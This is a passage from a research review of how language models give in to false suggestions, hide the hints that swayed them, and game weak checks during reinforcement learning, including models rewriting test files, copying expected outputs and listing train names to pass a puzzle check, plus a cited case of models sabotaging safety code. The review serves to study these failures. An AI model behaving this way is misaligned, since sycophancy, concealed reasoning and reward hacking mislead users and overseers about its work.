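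Wei and colleagues then trained the models on claims about ordinary text, such as whether a film review is positive, paired with user opinions that had no bearing on whether the claims were true. Although none of this material was mathematical, the three larger models afterwards rejected nearly all the false sums, regardless of the professor's opinion. Robustness learned on one subject therefore carried over to another, though the second was very easy arithmetic.

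### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used much harder problems. It started with more than 600 from 2025 mathematics competitions, too recent for most models to have seen in training. GPT-5-mini, working from a solution, rewrote each problem as a false but plausible statement. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and removed statements that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. The equivalent for the Natalia problem would be "Show that she sells 96 clips in all".

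A reply counted as sycophantic if it tried to prove the false statement without noticing the flaw. It passed if it identified the statement as false or proved the correct version without mentioning the error. GPT-5-mini classified each reply three times, and the majority label was used. These labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models and still "proved" 29% of the false statements. To see whether difficulty mattered, the researchers took the 321 statements from proof problems and split them by whether each model had solved the original problem. Difficulty is therefore relative to each model, and the split differs between them. The table shows how often each model accepted a false statement.

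| Model | All 504 statements | Proofs, original solved | Proofs, original not solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% | 23.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% | 12.2 |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 43.8% | 67.0% | 23.2 |
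| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 47.1% | 64.8% | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 13.6 |

Every model accepted false statements more often when it had not solved the original problem, but the gaps range from almost nothing to 28 percentage points. Petrov and colleagues write that all the models have substantially higher rates on unsolved problems, typically by more than 20%, with GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4 as exceptions. Only five of the ten models show an increase of more than 20 percentage points. If 20% means a relative increase, all eight of the other models exceed it, since even DeepSeek-V3.1's rise from 57.3% to 70.9% is an increase of 24%.

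Chance cannot explain the largest gaps. Based on the published rates, GPT-5 solved about a third of the proof problems, so its 26-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. Grok 4's gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large. A small language model graded the original proofs, and its errors would have misclassified some problems as solved or unsolved, which usually makes a gap look smaller than it is.

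Even when GPT-5 could prove the true theorem, it offered a proof of the false version more than a fifth of the time.

### False answers and false theorems

The other 183 statements come from problems with a definite final answer, which is much easier to check than a proof. The proof problems were also harder, so for each model the researchers picked a subset of them on which the model's accuracy was within 2% of its accuracy on the final-answer problems. Accuracy on both sets averaged about 80%. With difficulty roughly equal, most models still accepted more false statements from proof problems, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. Grok 4 and the two DeepSeek models accepted more from final-answer problems, by 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. How easily an answer can be checked therefore seems to matter separately from difficulty, but its effect depends on the model.

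Petrov and colleagues describe performance on the two kinds of problem as only weakly correlated, but their figures suggest a somewhat closer relationship. The overall and proof-only rates imply that GPT-5 accepted about 12% of the false final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 16% and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 75%. Across the ten models, these rates correlate at about 0.6 with the rates on proofs. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to very high.

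Even with a correlation of 0.6, predictions about particular models can be wrong. Grok 4 Fast accepted about 35% of the false final answers, more than twice Gemini's rate, but it accepted fewer false theorems than Gemini (42.8% compared with 49.5%). The final-answer test is easier to mark, but it would have misled someone choosing between the two models for work on proofs.

### Research problems with no answer

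Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, went beyond competition problems by paying mathematicians to write hard new ones. They rejected some of the submissions for contradicting themselves, lacking a necessary assumption or having no unique answer, and then gave 99 of these rejected problems to 11 models. A model passed only if it pointed out the flaw.

The best model, GLM-5, passed 49.5% of the time on average over three attempts. GPT-5 passed 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. As the researchers state, no model exceeds 50% on these averages, but six do if one success in three attempts is enough, and GLM-5 reaches 73.7%. Many models could therefore find a flaw but did not do so reliably.

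The ability to solve hard problems did not reliably predict whether a model would resist false suggestions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the 340 sound research-level problems, the most of any model, while GLM-5 solved 9.6%. Letting GPT-OSS-120B reason harder and longer raised its success on the sound problems from 18.5% to 29.7%, counting the best of three attempts. On the flawed problems, its success fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a small enough drop to be due to chance. Larger models sometimes did better on the flawed problems. Within the standard Qwen3 family, success rose from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 28% at 32 billion.

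These results show that models often miss flaws in hard problems, but they do not show that difficulty is the reason, because there was no matching set of flawed easy problems. The test also measures something a little different from sycophancy, since the flaws were in the question and no user vouched for a false answer. A model that calls many problems faulty would also score well, which may have helped GLM-5.

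### Weak models that gave in less on long problems

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 accepted false suggestions less often on harder problems. The study added a wrong answer to GSM8K problems, along with a user's claim to have calculated it and to be "pretty sure this is correct". GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer 24% to 32% of the time on a broad set of 500 problems, but never on a harder set of the 100 problems with the longest solutions. GPT-5.1 gave it 8% of the time on the harder set.

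Chang's explanation is that to accept a wrong answer, a model must build a plausible argument for it. A weak model cannot do this on a hard problem, so it either solves the problem or makes an unrelated mistake.

The paper's examples fit this explanation poorly. In the failures Chang analysed, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the user's was wrong, and then gave the user's answer anyway, without constructing any argument for it. GPT-5.1's overall rate was also slightly lower on the long problems than on the broader set (8.0% compared with 11.4%), although the difference could be due to chance.

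The figures for GPT-3.5 are also hard to interpret. The rates of 24% to 32% come from runs in which a second model judged each answer and could send it back. Another entry in the same table, for GPT-3.5 with the same method and the same 500 problems, lists a rate of 0%. With simpler prompts and no judge, GPT-3.5 accepted the false suggestions 68% and 87% of the time. According to the paper, the judge does not have the right answer, but the judge's prompt in the appendix includes it.

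A simpler explanation for the zero is that Chang counted a reply as sycophantic only if it matched the user's number. GPT-3.5 got 57 of the 100 long problems wrong, and each of those replies counted as resistance because it gave a wrong number other than the user's. In BrokenMath, a model that cannot solve the problem can still write a bad proof of the statement it was given, and that counts as giving in. The two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar behaviour. Even Chang's "hard" problems are grade-school arithmetic, far easier than anything in BrokenMath.

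### Admitting to a hint

If a model does give in, a reader might still notice if its chain of thought mentions the suggestion. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this with 12 open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from the harder GPQA. Each hint pointed to a wrong option and attributed it to a source, such as a Stanford professor, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, or a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model. A language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

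The models acknowledged influential hints 70% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the hint came from the professor and 36% when it was the supposed earlier answer. Many acknowledgements appeared only in the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final replies to the user.

Models that found these questions harder generally acknowledged hints less often, as we would expect if harder questions led models to conceal hints more. The six most accurate models acknowledged hints 78% of the time on average and the other six 60%, and the correlation between accuracy and acknowledgement is about 0.7. But the models also differ in training, so difficulty may not be the cause. OLMo-3.1-32B was among the less accurate models but had the third-highest acknowledgement rate, 81%.

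Random changes in the model's answers could also produce this pattern. OLMo-3-7B gets only 49% of GPQA questions right, so its answers are probably unstable, and some will switch to the hinted option by chance. Young's method counts these switches as influenced by the hint, though we wouldn't expect the chain of thought to mention a hint that had no effect. A comparison of MMLU with GPQA would have to subtract these cases to show that difficulty makes models less open about the influence of hints.

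Results from separate studies cannot fill this gap, because the rate at which a model acknowledges hints depends heavily on how it is tested. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time in Young's tests, compared with 39% in the earlier study whose hints Young adapted. Young used more explicit hints and thinks this explains part of the difference. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU with their own cues, and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

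### Missing knowledge or deference?

Some deference is sensible when a problem is hard. Suppose that a model's own answer is right with probability *a*, that the user's suggestion is right with probability *u*, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the model is right and not the user are

*a*(1 − *u*) : *u*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a model disagrees with a user who is right 70% of the time. If the model gets 98% of such problems right, it should keep its own answer, which the odds favor by 21 to 1. If it gets 30% right, it should accept the user's answer, which the odds favor by about 5 to 1. A model that used the same rule on every problem, choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right, would accept more false suggestions on hard problems than on easy ones.

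This would justify accepting an uncertain answer, but not writing a proof of a false theorem. A model that cannot determine whether a theorem is true can still report that it has not found a proof.

Results from BrokenMath suggest that missing knowledge only partly explains why models accept false theorems. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check each statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of accepting false ones fell by 34 points, so it must have been able to detect many of the flaws it had let pass. Deference to the user is not a full explanation either, because acceptance rose by up to 15.6 points when the researchers edited conversations so that a model seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself. A habit of treating any statement labelled as a theorem as true would fit both results. Models could easily pick up this habit from textbooks and competitions,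 where almost everything students have to prove is provable.

A model's knowledge still matters, at least for training. Wei and colleagues found that their training method worked reliably only after they removed training examples with claims that the model could not judge without the user's opinion. Without that step, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. Similar training achieved much less on competition problems, where models often cannot judge the claim. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B mostly on examples of good responses to false statements, and its rate of going along with such statements fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The models and the training differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but training that helps models reject false sums may not also work for false theorems.

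Young's results are also evidence against a simple link between difficulty and giving in to suggestions. Qwen3.5-27B answered 85% of the questions correctly without hints, but it followed 45% of the hints, the highest rate among the 12 models. OLMo-3-7B answered 68% correctly and followed 26% of the hints.

### Newer models

The most recent comparison comes from MathArena, a project that regularly tests new models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes its BrokenArXiv test, which takes statements from the abstracts of research papers published between February and April 2026 and makes them false, for example by reversing an implication. The model is asked to prove the altered statement. It passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot find a proof, so it can pass without knowing the paper.

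| Model | Resisted false research statements | Solved research questions | 2026 USA Math Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 45.0% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% | 47.0% |

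GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of research questions, but GPT-5.4 resisted more than twice as many false statements. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, resistance nearly doubled, rising 34 points, while the share of research questions solved rose by only 7 points. The test had 87 false statements, so chance cannot explain the rise in resistance. A model could also raise its score by declining to prove statements in general, but GPT-5.5 wrote nearly perfect proofs of true olympiad statements. Something other than mathematical ability must have changed, most likely how OpenAI trained the model.

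## Whether training on arithmetic and easy problems carries over

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. This training helps with other work only if what a model learns carries over, and bad habits could carry over too.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes solutions like the accepted ones more likely.

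### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. The problems ranged from fairly easy to competition level, so they went well beyond simple arithmetic. For fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. One version of the smaller model imitated solutions with long reasoning, and another imitated shorter solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

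| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, short reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Average, mathematics** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
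| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Average, other reasoning** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
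| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Average, non-reasoning** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The averages here are recalculated from the individual scores. The paper lists the reinforcement-learning model's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the model's four scores average 51.0. It still ranks first, about 6 points ahead of the better of the two fine-tuned versions.

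Reinforcement learning on maths raised the score on all 12 tests, although the gain in medicine was under 3 points. Fine-tuning raised scores in science and planning but lowered them in programming and medicine, and it lowered them sharply on the non-reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning also changed the model's word choices more than reinforcement learning did. When they asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about how to begin.

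Some of this damage is probably to the form of the model's answers, not to its knowledge. Guessing whether content is invented should give about 50% on HaluEval, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. The standard Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length or answer directly, scored 70.7% on HaluEval when it answered directly and 5.5% when it reasoned first. The two training methods also differed in learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. It was 50 times higher for fine-tuning.

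### An index that grows when the gain in maths is small

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the score before training, so a rise from 13.0% to 55.7% is a gain of 328%. The index is

100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

If a model's maths scores rose, a positive index means that its scores on other tests rose too. But because the index divides the gain on other tests by the gain in maths, a smaller gain in maths produces a higher index for the same gain elsewhere. For example, two models might each gain 10% on other tests. The one that gained 100% in maths would have an index of 10, while the one that gained only 2% would have an index of 500, even though training helped it less overall.

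This happened with the model that imitated short solutions. These are the figures for other reasoning, recalculated from the scores above:

| Training | Gain in maths | Gain in other reasoning | Index | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, long reasoning | 157% | 135% | 86 | −1 |
| Fine-tuned, short reasoning | 18% | 134% | 742 | −25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 176% | 148% | 84 | 15 |

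The paper lists 68.6 for the first model and 79.6 for the last, which reverses their order. The 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also the first model's ACPBench score.

Most of the apparent transfer comes from ACPBench. The untrained model scored only 10.7% on it, so a rise to between 65% and 70% counts as a gain of more than 500%. Such a low score on a multiple-choice test suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Learning to do so is little evidence of better reasoning. Without ACPBench, only reinforcement learning shows positive transfer. This supports Huan and colleagues' main conclusion, but the transfer is much smaller than it appears in their index.

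They also evaluated more than 20 existing models and report that reinforcement learning consistently led to higher indices than fine-tuning. This is nearly true for non-reasoning tests, where all nine of the fine-tuned models they list have a negative index and five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. On other reasoning tests, the groups overlap, with fine-tuned models ranging from −25 to 148 and reinforcement-learning models from 10 to 263. The groups also had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and so have more room to improve, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from models that already had this training.

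All these results measure whether accuracy transfers. A model that improves from 43% to 58% on GPQA may still be misled as easily as before by an irrelevant sentence or a user's wrong suggestion. To measure whether robustness transfers, researchers would need to add such disturbances to a fixed set of questions and test the model on them before and after training.

### From easy problems to hard ones

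Training can also carry over from one level of difficulty to another within a subject. Kordi and colleagues used their Rasch difficulty estimates to sort each of six test sets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The gains were usually largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, with some becoming losses. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upwards. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception, since training carried over moderately well between its groups for the Qwen models, though hardly at all for the Llama models. Even its hardest group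 is grade-school maths, so this is weak evidence about transfer to much harder problems.

The training sets were small, since a tenth of GSM8K's test questions is about 130 problems and a tenth of MuSR, a set of long mystery stories, is about 76. Kordi and colleagues left out two other test sets, with fewer than 55 questions per group, because the models did not learn much from them. The style of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the MATH problems made every model worse, so the researchers replaced many of them with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. A loss on a distant group could therefore come from imitating an unhelpful style as well as from the difference in difficulty.

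Earlier results were more encouraging. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training only on easy tasks could do better than training on tasks of all difficulties. Their problem-solving models did not always generalise from easy data to hard data, but their reward models, which score solutions, could. If that holds more widely, learning to judge solutions may transfer better from easy problems to hard ones than learning to write them.

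The studies differ in three ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Difficulty.** Sun and colleagues relied on human judgements, and Hase and colleagues used both human and model-based measures. Human ratings match model-relative difficulty poorly, so their "hard" sets may have included many questions that were easy for the models.
- **Distance.** Earlier studies mostly divided questions into two or three levels. With ten, the easiest and hardest groups are further apart.
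- **Training.** Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, while Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which carried over better in Huan and colleagues' comparison.

The studies also make different comparisons, so both findings could be true of the same model. A model might solve 40% of some hard questions before training, 41% after training on easy questions and 42% after training on hard ones. Easy data would then work almost as well as hard data, as Hase and colleagues found, but it would barely improve the model, as Kordi and colleagues often found.

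### How a weak check selects shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut as readily as a sound method, because the reward depends only on whether the answer passes the check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, 900 with sound reasoning and 100 with a shortcut. If the problem is easy and the check is good, 95% of the sound attempts and 5% of the shortcuts might pass. Shortcuts would then make up 5 of the 860 rewarded answers, or 0.6%. If the problem is hard and the check is weak, perhaps 20% of the sound attempts and 60% of the shortcuts would pass. Shortcuts would then make up 60 of the 240 rewarded answers, or 25%.

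Two things changed between these cases. Sound attempts passed less often, which can happen simply because the problem is harder and the model makes more mistakes. Shortcuts passed more often, which is a fault in the check. Changing one at a time gives the following shares of shortcuts among rewarded answers:

| | 5% of shortcuts pass | 60% of shortcuts pass |
|---|---|---|
| **95% of sound attempts pass** | 0.6% | 6.6% |
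| **20% of sound attempts pass** | 2.7% | 25% |

Shortcuts started at 10% of attempts, so their share grows only in the lower right cell. In general, the odds of a shortcut are multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds among rewarded answers = odds among attempts × (pass rate of shortcuts / pass rate of sound attempts)

Even a poor check can favour sound reasoning on easy problems, where sound reasoning nearly always works, but the same check can favour shortcuts on hard problems. A model could therefore learn good habits from arithmetic and bad ones from research problems, even if developers check its answers the same way in both cases.

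The effect also compounds. Real training changes a model gradually, but suppose for simplicity that each round's attempts have the same mix as the previous round's rewarded answers. With pass rates of 20% and 60%, the odds of a shortcut triple each time:

| Round | Attempts that are shortcuts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are sound and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 15% |
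| 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 5% |

A developer who tracked only the pass rate would see it double and miss that sound solutions had nearly disappeared. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone. The record of prompts, answers and the check's verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were right. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers independently and using the results to correct the training, which reversed the fall in correctness in their experiment with a language model. Sums are easy to audit, but auditing clinical advice requires an expert, who may also be wrong.

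### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

The share of wrong answers that a check accepts is a poor guide to how much damage the check will do. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training improves accuracy as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, and that the check's errors only slow the improvement. It tests this prediction on programming tasks. If, on the hard problem above, every right answer passes, shortcuts always give wrong answers, and no other wrong answers pass, then 18% of attempts are right and only 7% of the wrong ones pass. By that prediction, training should improve accuracy, yet shortcuts still take over because the model can learn to produce exactly the wrong answers that pass.

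In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how faulty checks affect training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect check and added faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final accuracy. Then they made the check accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it, and their accuracy rose but levelled off too low. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and invent its output. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

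*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies in this experiment of 85.6% with a perfect check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The models did not learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time. We would expect this if sound attempts passed more than half the time.

Their review also suggests that checks become less accurate outside easy maths. Rule-based checks accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science, often because a right answer is worded differently from the answer key. In one study, a checker without reference answers rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. Rejecting right answers lowers the pass rate of sound attempts, which gives shortcuts a relative advantage even if the check accepts them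 no more often.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on increasingly hard problems while keeping the same check. Each problem described some trains and their directions, and the model had to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The check tested only whether the model's answer gave the right direction for each train. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which is no harder when the rule is complicated. Across all the models, 40 answers used this shortcut in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its number of shortcut answers from 0 to 84.

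To detect the shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and applied the model's answer to the renamed problem, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names does not. They then trained two copies of one model, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. The first increasingly learned the shortcut, and the second did not. This is good evidence that the original check caused the behaviour, although it comes from one kind of logic puzzle.

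Weak checks do not always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, one with the usual three or so tests per task and the other with about a hundred. The smaller set of tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs. Yet the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly accepted programs stayed the same throughout the 400 training steps.

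A likely reason is that these programs contained unintentional bugs that differed from task to task. Listing train names works on every train problem, but a bug that happens to pass three tests on one task doesn't help with the next. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a more general exploit.

### From an arithmetic game to programming

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game to test whether reward hacking spreads from a simple task to others. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). It receives one file for its solution and another with the program that tests it, and it can edit both. It can therefore solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The researchers can always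 tell which it did, because the arithmetic is easy to check.

When eight models were rewarded just for passing the test, only two learned to cheat. The other models were also fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these solutions, although nobody had asked it to. This was enough to make several of them cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems by the end. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat.

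The researchers next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. They counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, such as programs that simply returned the expected outputs.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
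| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, cheated in 3% of cases after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated in the number game by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the trained models copied answers from the visible tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward.

The cheating percentages could have another explanation. They cover only solutions that pass the visible tests, so they rise if a model gets worse at honest programming. Suppose 3 out of 100 passing solutions are cheats. If the number of honest ones falls from 97 to 5, the cheating rate rises to 38% even though the model cheats no more often than before. Such a large fall may be unlikely, but reporting the number of cheats among all attempts would rule it out. Another language model judged which solutions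 were cheats, and its agreement with people was only moderate to substantial.

Cheating followed a similar pattern on a harder set of LeetCode programming problems but was less common. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, it was more common on harder problems. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models weren't trained on the LeetCode problems, and a shortcut learned elsewhere may be hard to adapt to a complicated problem.

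Khalifa and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reward hacking spreads beyond code, but they cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Those models were trained on realistic programming tasks, so the result does not show that cheating learned on arithmetic would spread as far.

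### Training against shortcuts

In the number game, removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating close to zero during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any method tried. Reducing the reward when the model tampered with a file also worked fairly well. Strict instructions not to tamper stopped most of the cheating, but the model's honest success rate fell to zero.

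The first two fixes require someone to recognise a cheat, which is easy in a number game. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead adds a reward learned from human demonstrations to the usual reward for passing the test. In the same number game, this pushed the model away from cheating, while ordinary reinforcement learning soon taught it to abandon the arithmetic and edit the test. This might suit work that people can demonstrate but find hard to score.

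Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to prevent shortcuts during supervised training. One of their tasks was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label followed the shortcut of checking only whether the first number is at least 5. The shortcut gives the right answer for 7 + 6 but the wrong one for 7 + 1.

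The method calculates how each training example would change the model and compares this with the change that would help on a separate set of reliable examples. It gives less weight to examples that would change it in a different direction or that mostly teach the final answer rather than the steps, and it removes part of their effect on the model. On sums where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the model got 3.2% right after ordinary training and 95.8% with the new method. Averaged over this task and two others, about company finances and cause and effect, accuracy on such problems rose from 19.4% to 87.9%.

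The model had only 3.2 million parameters, while the smallest model that Kordi and colleagues trained had about 1 billion. The results may also be sensitive to details, since another table in the paper gives an average of 74.2% for the same settings. The method needs reliable examples in which the shortcut does not decide the label. A program can generate any number of these for sums, but people may not know what the shortcuts are in clinical judgement.

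Cao and colleagues measured robustness directly but reported each task separately, so their results do not show whether a model that learned to resist the shortcut in sums would also resist one in company finances. Wei and colleagues found that training against sycophancy did carry over between subjects, but in the opposite direction, from claims about ordinary text to false sums.

The closest evidence for transfer from arithmetic comes from the number game, where penalising Qwen2.5-7B for tampering also reduced its cheating on ordinary programming problems. Its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. But its HumanEval rate was 3% before any of this training, so the penalty prevented some of the harm from the other training without making the model more robust than it was at the start.

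## What is seen in work that has no answer key

Few studies of professional work have no answer key at all. Some researchers alter exam questions, which have answer keys. Others ask people or language models to grade work that could be good in more than one way. Both kinds of study are closer than word problems to what people use language models for, but their measurements are less certain.

### Removing the right option

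In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Natalia's problem, in the same format, might offer 66, 74, 96 and "None of the other answers", and a model that had calculated 72 would choose the last.

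All six models did worse on the altered questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of them:

| Model | Original | Right option removed | Drop in points | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 | 1.7 |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each model lost.

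DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models in the test, lost the fewest points. Developers train such models largely on mathematics and programming, so this could suggest that robustness carries over to medicine. The last column of the table makes that look less likely for o3-mini. The column uses the Rasch formula to estimate how much harder the change made the questions for each model, assuming that all 68 were equally hard before the change. By this estimate, the change affected o3-mini as much as it affected Llama, and o3-mini lost fewer points because it started closer to a perfect score. The estimate is rough because o3-mini made only three mistakes on the original questions.

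The change also affects a medical question more than a sum. If 72 is missing from the options, every other number is wrong, but if the best treatment is missing, the next best may still be reasonable, and the model has to judge whether it counts as wrong. This is presumably why 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check. Models may also have learned from real exams that "none of the other answers" is seldom right, in which case their mistakes would reflect poor exam technique more than poor medical ability.

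### Irrelevant details about the patient

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 150 MedQA questions and added an opening that gave the patient's sex and race, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Six models answered each question once without an opening and once with each of six openings. The opening changed the answer in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

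Much of this may be noise. The models chose their words partly at random, so an answer could change even when the question did not, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. Some of the openings also contradicted the question. One introduced a 45-year-old white male, but the question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision. A patient's sex also matters for some diagnoses, so not every change of answer is a mistake.

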